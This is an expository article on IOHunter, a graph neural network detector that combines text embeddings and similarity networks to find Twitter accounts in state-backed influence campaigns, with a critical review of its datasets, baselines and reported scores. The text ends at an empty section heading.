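# IOHunter: a graph model for finding the accounts behind state-backed information operations

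## Information operations and the detectors that came before IOHunter

IOHunter is a machine-learning system that finds social media accounts taking part in state-backed influence campaigns. It combines a language model's analysis of each account's posts with a network that links accounts that behave alike. Minici, Luceri and colleagues first described it in a December 2024 preprint, *IOHunter*, and published the final version in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI-25, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. Marco Minici works at Italy's National Research Council and the University of Pisa, Francesco Fabbri at Spotify, and Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara at the University of Southern California. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for part of the work.

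An information operation (IO) is a coordinated, covert effort to manipulate public debate. In the IOHunter research, the term covers campaigns on Twitter (now X) that the platform itself attributed to a state, and an IO driver is an account that the platform identified as taking part in one. The labels therefore depend on Twitter's own investigations. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2024), whose detectors IOHunter was meant to improve on, acknowledge in *Unmasking the web of deceit* that outsiders do not know exactly how Twitter identified the accounts. If Twitter missed a driver and the account ended up among the legitimate ones, correctly detecting it counts as a false positive.

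Much of the earlier research assessed accounts one at a time. According to Minici and colleagues, it focused on bots, which are accounts run by software, and on trolls, the human operators who work for a state. Researchers looked for unusual posting rates, deceptive language or suspicious sequences of actions. But an account in a well-run campaign can look ordinary. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) describes 260 accounts from an Ecuadorian campaign that mixed political commentary with posts about Real Madrid and shopping offers. Each account could pass for a person with a few interests, but the accounts' daily activity tended to rise and fall together. Of the 33,670 possible pairs, 5,810 had a correlation above 0.8.

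Detecting groups of accounts brings a different problem, since football fans and party activists also share the same things on the same evening. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) presented a classifier that could reliably separate known patterns of campaign activity from the normal coordination of Twitter communities. It did worse on campaigns and communities that were not in its training data, a weakness that has persisted in the field since.

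### From shared links to a similarity network

The raw material is a record of who shared what. Suppose three accounts have shared three links between them:

| | Newspaper front page | Article on an obscure site | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Account B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Account C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight of the link | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.39 |

The counts form a bipartite graph, with accounts on one side, links on the other, and a line wherever an account shared a link. A link to a newspaper's front page is weak evidence of coordination because so many accounts share it. Researchers therefore weight each item by its rarity, using TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), a formula from document search. In the version in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026), an item's weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number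 of accounts and n is the number that used the item. All three accounts shared the front page, so its weight is ln 2, or 0.69. Only C shared the recipe, so its weight is ln 4, or 1.39.

Multiplying counts by weights turns each account into a list of numbers: A becomes (0.69, 1.83, 0), B becomes (0.69, 0.92, 0) and C becomes (0.69, 0, 1.39). Cosine similarity compares two lists by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the product of their vector lengths. The result is 1 when two accounts share the same items in the same proportions and 0 when they share nothing. A and B score 0.96, B and C score 0.27, and A and C score 0.16. B and C would have scored 0.50 on raw counts, so the weighting roughly halved a similarity that came entirely from the front page.

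The last step removes the links and connects the accounts directly, using the cosines as edge weights. The result is a similarity network.

A high cosine similarity can mislead, however, because TF-IDF discounts popular items but does not adjust for account activity, and two very busy accounts will overlap a good deal by chance. Silva and colleagues measured this effect by comparing real pairs of accounts with randomised pairs that had the same activity levels. Among hashtag users in data on a Cuban campaign, the typical chance similarity between two equally active accounts was about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses and above 0.9 at 500. Two real pairs both had a similarity near 0.74, but chance would produce a match that close less than 1 percent of the time for the quieter pair and more than 90 percent of the time for the busier one.

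### Five traces and one fused network

Links are only one thing that accounts can have in common. Luceri and colleagues built a separate network for each of five behaviours, which they call traces, and IOHunter uses essentially the same five:

- **Co-retweet:** two accounts retweet the same tweets.
- **Co-URL:** they share the same links.
- **Hashtags:** they use the same hashtags, in the 2024 paper the same sequence of hashtags within a tweet.
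- **Fast retweet:** they retweet the same material within ten seconds of its appearance, which suggests automation.
- **Text similarity:** they post tweets with similar wording.

Campaigns differ a great deal in which of these they rely on. Luceri and colleagues counted what share of each campaign set's drivers each network captured:

| | Egypt and UAE | Cuba | Iran | Russia | China | Venezuela |
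|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast retweet | 11% | 71% | 22% | 34% | 12% | 61% |
| Co-retweet | 76% | 94% | 62% | 59% | 58% | 85% |
| Co-URL | 89% | 44% | 61% | 94% | 77% | 91% |
| Hashtags | 70% | 82% | 25% | 60% | 17% | 38% |
| Text similarity | 81% | 73% | 64% | 90% | 32% | 77% |
| All five, fused | 96% | 97% | 87% | 97% | 84% | 96% |

A detector built on shared links would find nearly all the Russian drivers but miss more than half of the Cuban ones. With co-retweets, the results would be roughly reversed. Luceri told the university's news service that relying on co-retweets alone would work well for Cuba and Venezuela but poorly for Russia (Chan, *Detecting Influence Campaigns on X with AI and Network Science*).

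Behaviour also varies within a single campaign. Luceri and colleagues found little overlap between the groups of drivers engaged in different behaviours. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) reports the same division of labour across 26 labelled operations.

The fused similarity network therefore links two accounts if any of the five networks links them. In the toy case, if A and C had posted none of the same links but kept retweeting the same politician's tweets, the fused network would still join them. Fusion raises coverage to between 84 and 97 percent of drivers (last row of the table). However, an edge in the unweighted version no longer shows which behaviour produced it or how strong the resemblance was.

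Pooling the traces does not help every method. Iannucci and colleagues look for groups of accounts with unusually synchronised timing. Their method recovered operations less well from combined networks than from single behaviours with a strong signal. The combined networks contained tight clusters of mostly legitimate accounts.

### Edge filtering, node pruning and node2vec+RF

Luceri and colleagues used 49 million tweets to compare three ways of using a similarity network to decide whether each account is a driver. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen driver above a randomly chosen legitimate account. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

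Edge filtering, the usual method at the time, deletes all but the strongest edges and flags the accounts that still have one. Earlier researchers had kept, for instance, only the top 0.5 percent of co-retweet and co-URL similarities, or only pairs of texts with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For most traces, these cut-offs were stricter than the ones that worked best on the labelled campaigns. The earlier researchers had no labels to tune against, and Luceri and colleagues suspect they chose strict cut-offs to avoid accusing innocent people. Even with tuned cut-offs, the AUC ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, depending on the trace.

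Node pruning asks a different question of the same network. Edge filtering finds accounts that closely resemble at least one other account, whereas node pruning finds accounts that resemble many others, even if only weakly. It ranks them by eigenvector centrality, a score in which each account's value is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' values, so that links to well-connected accounts count for more. Accounts above a threshold get the label of IO driver. The ranking itself needs no labelled examples, although Luceri and colleagues did use labels to pick the best settings when they compared the two methods. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are drivers, rose by 0.42 on average with about the same recall, which is the share of drivers that the detector catches. (Chan's article turns this into "42% higher precision", but the gain is 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

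On the fused network, node pruning reached an average AUC of about 0.83, and restoring the edge weights did not improve it. Results ranged from 0.97 for Cuba to 0.70 for Egypt and the UAE, where the hashtag network alone reached 0.84. Averaging the published figures for each campaign set gives 0.82 for the co-URL network alone, only slightly below the fused network. At least with this method, the coverage shown in the table above is probably a better argument for fusion than the AUC.

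Node pruning has also worked poorly on other campaigns. When Pote and colleagues tried it on 26 campaigns, at least 60 percent of all possible pairs of accounts in every fused network had an edge. In networks that dense, centrality does little to distinguish accounts. They used somewhat different traces, including posting within the same half hour, which may explain some of the density. The six fused networks in the IOHunter paper are far sparser, and their published sizes imply that between 0.2 and 5 percent of possible pairs have an edge. The method's results seem to depend heavily on how the network is built.

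The strongest of the three detectors, and the main one IOHunter has to beat, is node2vec+RF. It represents each account as an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar items get similar numbers. The node2vec algorithm creates these embeddings by taking many short random walks through the network and giving similar numbers to accounts that appear on the same walks. Luceri and colleagues used 128 numbers per account. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on the embeddings of accounts with known labels.

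In tenfold cross-validation, where each tenth of the accounts serves once as the test set, node2vec+RF averaged an AUC of about 0.94 and a precision of 0.96 on the fused networks. Removing the co-retweet trace lowered its performance most, and removing fast retweets lowered it least. When the researchers merged all the countries' campaigns into one network, precision was still 0.95 and the AUC was 0.92, but recall was 0.70. The detector flagged few accounts wrongly but missed about three drivers in ten. Later researchers reused the method. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025), for example, uses it to test new ways of building networks on an Iranian and a Chinese campaign.

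The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either of them is low. On this measure, node2vec+RF scored 0.82. For IOHunter, Minici and colleagues instead report Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 score for drivers and the F1 score for legitimate accounts, which gives the rare class as much weight as the common one.

Suppose 33 of 1,000 accounts are drivers and a detector flags no accounts. It classifies 96.7 percent of the accounts correctly. Its F1 is 0.98 for legitimate accounts and 0 for drivers, so its Macro-F1 is about 0.49. On data this imbalanced, a detector can score near 0.5 without finding any drivers. This also means that the 0.82 from 2024 and the Macro-F1 figures in the IOHunter paper are not on the same scale.

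### The two gaps

node2vec+RF is precise, but it takes no account of what people write. The text similarity trace comes closest, but it uses the words only to decide whether to draw an edge between two accounts. Two accounts that copy each other's praise of a president are therefore linked in the same way as two that copy each other's football chants. The classifier can't use information from the content itself, such as a campaign's favourite subjects or stock phrases.

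The other gap is that node2vec learns a separate set of numbers for each account in its training network and has no rule for producing them for an account that appears later. This did not matter in the 2024 tests, because the accounts whose labels the classifier had to predict were already in the network when node2vec ran. To check a new account, a platform would have to add it to the network and run node2vec again. It would also have to retrain the random forest, because a new run generally gives accounts different numbers. The hardest case is a campaign from a new country that has no accounts in common with earlier campaigns.

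Minici and colleagues addressed the second problem with a graph neural network (GNN), which classifies each node of a graph using its own features and those of its neighbours. A GNN learns one set of weights for combining those features and applies it to every node, so it can score an account that was not in its training data as long as the account has features and a place in a network. IOHunter includes the text of posts among those features.

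## How IOHunter classifies an account

IOHunter blends descriptions of an account's posts and of its place in the fused similarity network into a single list of numbers. A GNN then mixes in the lists of neighbouring accounts and outputs the probability that the account is an IO driver.

### Describing the posts and the network

IOHunter represents an account's posts using Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The version it uses is multilingual, so posts with the same meaning should get similar embeddings even in different languages. IOHunter embeds each post separately and averages the results.

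Minici and colleagues keep Sentence-BERT frozen, so training never changes its weights. This reduces the computation needed for training and keeps the text embeddings comparable between countries. They cite *Position* (2024), a position paper on reusable graph models by Mao, Chen and colleagues, who argue that a shared text encoder lets one model train on graphs whose original features had nothing in common.

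Averaging loses information. If an account posts about football nine times and praises a president once, football will dominate its embedding. The average also omits the order, timing and number of posts. These losses could matter for campaigns like the Ecuadorian one, whose accounts posted about both politics and Real Madrid.

IOHunter describes the network much more crudely. It counts the account's neighbours in the fused network and assigns the count to a range, or bucket. It then writes the bucket as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that bucket's position and 0 everywhere else. If the buckets were 0–9, 10–49, 50–199 and 200 or more, an account with 60 neighbours would become (0, 0, 1, 0).

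This encoding comes from *On Positional and Structural Node Features for Graph Neural Networks* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on using GNNs on graphs whose nodes have no features of their own. The paper distinguishes structural features, which describe what a node's surroundings look like, from positional features, which describe where the node is in the network. In one test, a GNN predicted how busy Brazilian airports were from the network of air routes, with 76 percent accuracy using bucketed neighbour counts and 70 percent using exact counts.

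Neighbour counts did badly when a node's location in the network mattered. In a citation network of scientific papers, a GNN that averages over neighbours identified the topic of 37 percent of papers when given exact neighbour counts and 75 percent when given embeddings based on random walks. node2vec also uses random walks, so IOHunter's inputs leave out the kind of information that node2vec+RF depends on.

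IOHunter can count an account's neighbours in any network, whereas node2vec's numbers can't be compared across networks. But whether a count is high or low depends on the network. The published network sizes imply that the average account has about 23 neighbours in the Venezuelan network and 478 in the Cuban one, so 100 neighbours is a lot in the first and few in the second. Minici and colleagues don't say how many buckets they sort the counts into, where the boundaries are, or whether all countries share them.

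### Blending the two with a gate

Call the text embedding c and the one-hot vector g. IOHunter computes four lists from them, each 128 numbers long, and then multiplies them in pairs. In slightly simplified notation:

| | Text | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | c | g |
| Transformed input | t = ReLU(W₁c + b₁) | s = ReLU(W₂g + b₂) |
| Gate | α = ReLU(W₃g + b₃) | β = ReLU(W₄c + b₄) |
| Gated result | α ⊙ t | β ⊙ s |

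Each W is a matrix of learned weights and each b is a list of learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The inputs cross over in the gate row: the network description g determines how much of each text number gets through, and the text c does the same for the network numbers. IOHunter then joins the two results end to end:

z = (α ⊙ t) ‖ (β ⊙ s)

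Here ‖ means concatenation, so z has 256 numbers. z then passes through two more layers, each with its own weights and a ReLU, before it reaches the GNN.

For a small example, suppose that each list has only two numbers. The first number in t is high for praise of a president and the second is high for football. Two accounts have posted the same things, so both have t = (2, 1), but one has few neighbours and the other has many:

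| | Few neighbours | Many neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| W₃g + b₃ | (0.4, 1.0) | (1.5, −0.3) |
| Gate α, after ReLU | (0.4, 1.0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Gated text α ⊙ t | (0.8, 1.0) | (3.0, 0) |

For the well-connected account, the gate amplifies the political signal and sets the football signal to zero. The other gate works in the same way. If that account has s = (0.5, 1) and its text produces β = (0, 2), its gated network description is (0, 2) and z is (3, 0, 0, 2). In the real model, the individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

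Minici and colleagues call this mechanism cross-attention and say it was loosely inspired by *Multimodal Categorization of Crisis Events in Social Media* (Abavisani, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The model in that paper classified tweets about natural disasters from their text and images, using gates that let one of the two suppress misleading features in the other. Those gates used a sigmoid function, which always gives a value between 0 and 1, so they could only shrink a number. IOHunter's gates use ReLU, which can give exactly zero and has no upper limit, so they can delete a number or amplify it.

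Despite its name, IOHunter's gate works differently from attention in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer compares a "query" from one item with "keys" from many items, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. The gate involves only one account at a time and makes no such comparisons, and its weights don't have to add up to a fixed total.

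The one-hot input also limits the gate α. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so α works like a lookup table with one entry per bucket. Every account in a bucket gets the same gate on its text, whoever its neighbours are. With ten buckets, the model would have only ten text gates for a whole country. The list s is also the same for every account in a bucket, although β varies between accounts because it depends on the text.

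Two accounts with identical posts and 60 neighbours each have the same z, even if one belongs to a cluster of drivers and the other to a crowd of football fans. Only the GNN can separate them. The gate still seems useful, since average Macro-F1 was 96.4 percent with it and 88.8 percent when Minici and colleagues simply joined the two inputs.

### Mixing in the neighbours

Minici and colleagues use two standard kinds of GNN, GraphSAGE and the graph convolutional network (GCN), without specifying which one produced IOHunter's published scores. A common form of the GraphSAGE layer is:

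h′ = ReLU(W₅h + W₆m)

Here h is the account's current list of numbers, which starts as the refined z, and m is the average of its neighbours' lists. W₅ and W₆ are learned matrices, and h′ is the account's new list. A GCN layer instead uses the same matrix for the account and its neighbours, and gives less weight to neighbours with many links.

The effect is easier to see if each list is a single number, with W₅ = 1 and W₆ = 2. Both accounts from the previous example have h = 0.2. The first account's neighbours average 0.9, so its new value is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.0. The second account's neighbours average 0.1, so its new value is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. The classifier now receives a different value for each account.

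IOHunter has two such layers, so an account's score depends on its neighbours and on their neighbours. A final step converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

Averaging over neighbours works best when linked accounts tend to have the same label. According to Mao and colleagues, a single GNN can do well on networks where linked nodes tend to share a label or on networks where they don't, but not on both, so they advise against basing a general node classifier on just one GNN. IOHunter uses a single GNN, although Minici and colleagues note that their six networks differ widely in how often linked accounts share a label, and that links between accounts with different labels may hurt standard GNNs.

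### Why it can score new accounts and new countries

A GNN applies the same learned weights to every account. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), which introduced GraphSAGE, presented this sharing of weights as a way to embed nodes that were absent during training.

To score a new account, a platform would embed the account's posts, compare its sharing behaviour with other accounts' to find its neighbours, look up its bucket and run the trained layers. For a new country, the platform would build that country's fused network and score every account in it the same way.

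The choice of GNN may matter here. *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) notes that a GCN can also handle new nodes, but its inventors designed it to label the remaining nodes of one known graph, and what it learns may depend strongly on that graph. Either GNN can score accounts it wasn't trained on, but the scores may be inaccurate. A new account may have too few posts and neighbours to reveal much, and accounts from a new country may have a different spread of neighbour counts from those in the training data.

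### Training

Training adjusts the blending layers and the GNN together to minimise binary cross-entropy, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the labels. For one account the loss is:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for an IO driver and 0 for a legitimate account, and p is the model's predicted probability that the account is a driver. A driver adds 0.11 to the loss if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

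The formula gives drivers no extra weight, even though they are only 2 to 3 percent of accounts in the Cuban and Chinese data. Minici and colleagues allow for this imbalance by using Macro-F1 to decide when to stop training. They check it on a separate validation set after each pass through the data, and stop when it has not improved for 20 to 30 passes or when they reach 1,000 passes. They also use dropout, which randomly switches off 20 percent of the units during training so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.

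Each training step uses the whole graph. In the single-country tests, the graph therefore includes the accounts the model will later classify, with their posts and links but presumably not their labels. These tests don't measure how well the model handles accounts that join the network after training.

### Is it a graph foundation model?

The paper's full title describes IOHunter as a "Graph Foundation Model" (GFM). Minici and colleagues use the term for a model that can learn from large and varied graph data and adapt quickly to new tasks or datasets, unlike GNNs that start from scratch each time. Their claims vary in strength. They call the work "a step toward" such models in the abstract, but they call IOHunter "a novel GFM" in the conclusion and refer to "massive pre-training" elsewhere.

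IOHunter uses Sentence-BERT, which was already trained, and the layer sizes suggest that the rest of the model has only a few hundred thousand weights. For the transfer experiments, the authors pretrained this part on labelled accounts from five countries and tested it on the sixth. The six networks contain 70,381 accounts in total, so each pretraining set had between about 48,000 and 70,000, not all of them used for training. For the main results within each country, IOHunter is a graph neural network trained from scratch on that country's data alone, which is the approach the authors say foundation models are meant to replace.

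The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which argues that transfer learning makes such models possible and scale makes them powerful. In *Graph Foundation Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) define a graph foundation model as one that benefits from pretraining on broad graph data and can adapt to a wide range of graph tasks. They expect pretraining to use unlabelled data and new abilities to appear as models grow. They also want one model to handle different kinds of task, such as classifying nodes, predicting missing links and classifying whole graphs. IOHunter uses labelled data and performs one task, and nobody has shown that it gains new abilities with scale.

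Under some other definitions, IOHunter is an early foundation model for a single task. Mao and colleagues include task-specific models, which do one job on many datasets, and "primitive" ones that generalise to only a few datasets and tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also include a task-specific category in their survey of the field, and they list supervised pretraining as a legitimate strategy. Perhaps the closest parallel is GridFM, a planned model for power grids that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Graph Foundation Models*. It is meant to transfer from one country's grid to another's, much as IOHunter is meant to transfer between countries' campaigns.

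But the examples in these papers are broader than IOHunter. GridFM's developers want it to both detect faults and predict peak loads. OFA, one of Mao and colleagues' "primitive" models, trains on citation networks, molecules and knowledge graphs, and handles three kinds of task. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) excludes even OFA from its benchmark, because OFA needs labelled data for pretraining. IOHunter would be excluded for the same reason.

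Expectations have also risen since 2024. *The Universal Classifier for Graph Learning* (2026) presents one pretrained model that handles node, link and whole-graph tasks on graphs outside its training data. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026) tests its model on 26 graphs from diverse fields without further training. By contrast, IOHunter's graphs all come from Twitter and were built the same way.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) uses the term "graph foundation model" for a spectrum of models, from those that perform several tasks on one graph to those that transfer across graphs and fields. IOHunter doesn't fit neatly at either end because it performs the same task on different graphs. In *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026) consider the term "not well-defined in itself" and ask researchers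 to state what their models can be applied to. They also found that six of the nine graph foundation models they tested always did worse than well-tuned ordinary GNNs.

By that standard, "a step toward" is fair but "massive pre-training" is not. A more informative description of IOHunter would be a supervised, single-task detector that can be pretrained on several countries' campaigns.

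## The campaign data and the comparison with earlier detectors

Minici and colleagues tested IOHunter on six sets of Twitter accounts, each combining IO drivers from one country with control accounts that had used the same hashtags. The drivers come from an archive of tweets that Twitter released to researchers after suspending accounts for taking part in state-backed campaigns. By the time Luceri and colleagues used the archive, it held more than 141 datasets from 21 countries. The archive, which is no longer public, included every tweet a driver had posted since opening the account, even those unrelated to the campaign.

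A detector also needs legitimate accounts to learn from. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) supplied them in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, for 26 campaigns that Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors. For each campaign, they listed the drivers' hashtags and searched for other accounts that had used the same hashtag on the same day. If a driver posted with #election on 10 September 2019, any other account that used it that day could become a control account. The researchers downloaded up to 100 posts from each control account from the matching dates, including posts on other subjects. They collected 303,000 control accounts and more than 13 million posts.

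The control accounts are only assumed to be legitimate. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a driver who uses #crypto. Matching on that hashtag could bring cryptocurrency spammers into the control group, and a detector that correctly flagged them as coordinated would be marked wrong. The matching is also loose. In the median campaign, control accounts used 31 percent of the drivers' hashtags and posted on 44 percent of the days when drivers were active. Drivers who never used hashtags may have no real counterparts, and very popular hashtags bring in unusually active accounts.

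Repeating the collection would now be prohibitively expensive, because Twitter has closed the interface the researchers used. According to its data page for *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), the Observatory on Social Media offers the files only to academic institutions and turns down requests from seven countries, including China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. It also asks each researcher to download no more than one file a day, and the Cuban campaign alone fills 124 files.

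### The six graphs

Minici and colleagues built one fused similarity network per country. The driver numbers below are calculated from the shares they published. The last column gives the number of drivers in the 2024 study that introduced node pruning and node2vec+RF.

| | Accounts | Share of IO drivers | Drivers (approx.) | Drivers in Luceri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 9,242 | 35.7% | 3,300 | 240 (with Egypt) |
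| Cuba | 19,822 | 2.3% | 460 | 503 |
| Russia | 666 | 38.4% | 260 | 3,487 |
| Venezuela | 4,980 | 10.6% | 530 | 33 |
| Iran | 12,977 | 32.2% | 4,180 | 209 |
| China | 22,694 | 3.3% | 750 | 5,191 |

The two papers cover the same countries but mostly different accounts. Only Cuba looks like the same campaign in both, so the older detectors' 2024 scores can't be used to check their scores here.

Minici and colleagues don't say which campaigns went into each graph. The Russian graph is far too small to include the largest Russian campaign in the collection, which has 3,293 drivers. The best fit is the campaign that Seckin and colleagues call Russia_2, with 361 drivers and 2,175 control accounts, since the other three have only 80 drivers between them. The "Russia" result therefore probably describes one mid-sized operation. The Iranian graph appears to contain about 4,180 drivers, more than the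 4,091 in the collection's six Iranian campaigns combined. Minici and colleagues may have worked from an earlier version of the data.

The graphs also leave out many accounts. The Cuban campaign has 503 drivers and 30,099 control accounts, but only about 460 of the drivers and 19,400 of the controls appear in the graph. The rest presumably didn't resemble any other account closely enough to get an edge. If so, the scores exclude roughly one Cuban driver in eleven, because a driver outside the graph doesn't count as a miss.

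### The main test

For each country, Minici and colleagues randomly assigned 60 percent of the accounts to training, 20 percent to validation and 20 percent to the final test. They repeated this with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and averaged the Macro-F1 scores:

| | Node pruning | Text alone | node2vec+RF | GNN, inputs simply joined | IOHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
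| UAE | 84.66 | 86.23 | 96.97 | 98.53 | 98.76 |
| Cuba | 57.92 | 90.43 | 91.53 | 85.22 | 98.93 |
| Russia | 87.65 | 84.03 | 83.43 | 90.04 | 92.28 |
| Venezuela | 95.05 | 92.74 | 90.32 | 97.46 | 99.11 |
| Iran | 60.83 | 85.18 | 80.50 | 95.12 | 96.61 |
| China | 63.66 | 75.85 | 83.89 | 66.42 | 92.90 |
| Average | 74.96 | 85.74 | 87.77 | 88.80 | 96.43 |

The text-only detector averages the Sentence-BERT embeddings of an account's five most popular tweets and passes the average to a small neural network. The "GNN, inputs simply joined" column gives results for a graph neural network that receives the same kinds of text and network features as IOHunter but joins them without a gate.

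IOHunter came first in all six countries. The Cuban test set has about 3,960 accounts, some 90 of them drivers, and IOHunter's Macro-F1 of 98.93 there corresponds to about four misclassified accounts. The score for node2vec+RF corresponds to roughly 30.

The Russian result is much less certain. Its test set has only about 133 accounts, so one changed prediction moves the score by nearly a point. Minici and colleagues mark IOHunter's lead over the runner-up as statistically significant everywhere except the UAE. But a two-sample t-test on the published Russian means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.2, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. A test that paired the two models' scores on each split might give a lower value, but the researchers don't say whether theirs was paired.

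Node pruning's poor result in Cuba is odd, since the method reached an AUC of 0.97 there in 2024 on what seems to be the same campaign. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because with so few drivers, a detector can rank them well and still flag many more legitimate accounts than drivers. The stricter hashtag rule in the 2024 network may also have contributed.

### Where the gains arise

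The largest gain over node2vec+RF was in Iran, where Minici and colleagues report a relative improvement of 20 percent, or 16.1 points. The plain GNN already scored 95.12 there without the gate, so about nine tenths of the gain came from giving a GNN both the text and the network.

A better network might also have closed some of the gap. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* linked accounts that repeatedly took part in the same topics over time, then used node2vec and a random forest as before. It reached a Macro-F1 of 0.90 on Iranian data from the Seckin collection and 0.85 on Chinese data, compared with 0.8050 and 0.8389 for node2vec+RF in the IOHunter tests. The campaigns and test procedures may not match, so this is only weak evidence that the older classifier did badly on the Iranian data partly because of the network it was given.

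The gate improves on simple joining by an average of 7.6 points, but nearly nine tenths of the total gain comes from Cuba and China. In those two campaigns, the plain GNN's scores varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 17.9 and 21.1, compared with 0.4 and 1.0 for IOHunter. Minici and colleagues conclude that the gate makes training more stable.

Failed training runs are the most likely explanation for what went wrong on the Cuban and Chinese data, because they would account for the published figures in both countries. A model that flags no one scores about 49 in either country. If one of the five Cuban runs scored about 49 and the other four about 94, the mean would be 85.2 and the standard deviation 17.9 (dividing by five), as published. For China, three runs at about 49 and two at about 92 would give the published mean of 66.4 and standard deviation of 21.1. Other combinations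 could produce the same figures, and Minici and colleagues don't list the individual runs.

If that is right, the plain GNN was only about 0.6 points behind IOHunter in China when training worked, and about 4.8 behind in Cuba. The gate's average advantage would shrink from 7.6 points to 1.8. The stopping rule may have caused the failures. With so few drivers and no extra weight on them, a model could flag nobody for 20 to 30 passes, which would end training. If so, waiting longer before stopping or using a weighted loss might prevent the failures, but Minici and colleagues don't report trying either.

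They did test what happens when IOHunter loses one of its inputs:

| | Without graph | Without text | Full IOHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 98.46 | 82.54 | 98.76 |
| Cuba | 96.16 | 86.86 | 98.93 |
| Russia | 89.80 | 88.04 | 92.28 |
| Venezuela | 86.86 | 98.34 | 99.11 |
| Iran | 91.73 | 84.35 | 96.61 |
| China | 57.22 | 91.05 | 92.90 |
| Average | 86.76 | 88.53 | 96.43 |

The more useful input varies by country. Text alone was nearly sufficient in the UAE, while the network alone was nearly sufficient in Venezuela and China. Choosing the better of the two reduced models for each country would give an average of 94.3, about two points below the full model, but nobody could make that choice in advance for a new campaign. Much of IOHunter's practical value within a country may be that it does well without anyone having to know which input to rely on.

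However, "without graph" could mean either a text classifier that uses no network or a GNN that loses the neighbour counts but still averages over neighbours. The second reading seems more likely, because Minici and colleagues describe testing GNNs on text features alone, and their "without cross-attention" row repeats the plain GNN's scores exactly. If so, the 98.46 for the UAE still depends partly on the network, and the table understates how much the graph contributes.

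### Full timelines and cropped ones

Scores this high raise the question of what the model has learned to recognise. Drivers come with their whole posting history, and control accounts with a few days of it. The averages below use the totals from Seckin and colleagues for the campaigns that best fit each graph:

| | Posts per driver | Posts per control account |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 362 | 36 |
| Cuba | 9,547 | 45 |
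| Russia | 2,551 | 42 |
| Venezuela | 1,704 | 41 |
| Iran | 1,273 | 43 |
| China | 4,052 | 45 |

Seckin and colleagues warn that such differences might affect detection algorithms, and suggest choosing drivers and control accounts that were active over the same periods. Minici and colleagues don't mention doing this. Luceri and colleagues had a similar worry that their own control accounts might form separate networks simply because they use keywords at different rates from the drivers.

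Nobody has shown that IOHunter exploits the cropping, but it could do so in two ways. First, an account with thousands of posts has had more chances to post the same link or retweet the same post as another account, so a long record can raise its neighbour count. Second, an account's averaged text embedding is steadier when it covers many posts. If posts were independent, the standard deviation of an average over 45 posts would be about 15 times that of an average over 9,547. A classifier could learn that accounts near the centre of the embedding space tend to be drivers without learning anything about propaganda.

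Some of the results count against cropping as the main explanation. IOHunter scored 98.76 in the UAE, where the gap in post numbers is smallest, at about ten to one, and scored lower in China, where the gap is about ninety to one. The text-only detector used five tweets per account, which removes most of the difference in averaging, and it still reached 90.43 in Cuba. But the two sets of tweets still differ in timing, because the control accounts' tweets all come from days when they used a campaign hashtag, while a driver's five most popular tweets can come from any point in several years.

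Every method in the comparison was tested on the same data, but the way the data was collected could still have affected some results more than others. IOHunter and the plain GNN had the same information, so the collection method probably doesn't explain the difference between them. node2vec+RF had no access to the text and couldn't have benefited from any clue that the cropping left there, so its lower score could be partly an artefact. The absolute scores could also be inflated, and a platform with complete records for every account shouldn't expect only four mistakes in 4,000.

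The best outside evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu (2026), who used IOHunter as one of the baselines for their own detector in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*. They used 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive and chose control accounts with similar topics and volumes of activity. On unseen accounts from the training campaigns, IOHunter had a Macro-F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.91 for Tian and Rizoiu's detector, 0.89 for a detector based on the fused network, and 0.88 for a text classifier.

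This makes it unlikely that IOHunter's success comes entirely from unequal post numbers. Its lead was also much smaller than in the original tests. Not all of the shrinkage can be attributed to better matching, because Tian and Rizoiu also used mostly English-language campaigns and test sets with equal numbers of drivers and legitimate accounts. They don't say which of Luceri and colleagues' classifiers they ran on the fused network.

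### Random splits

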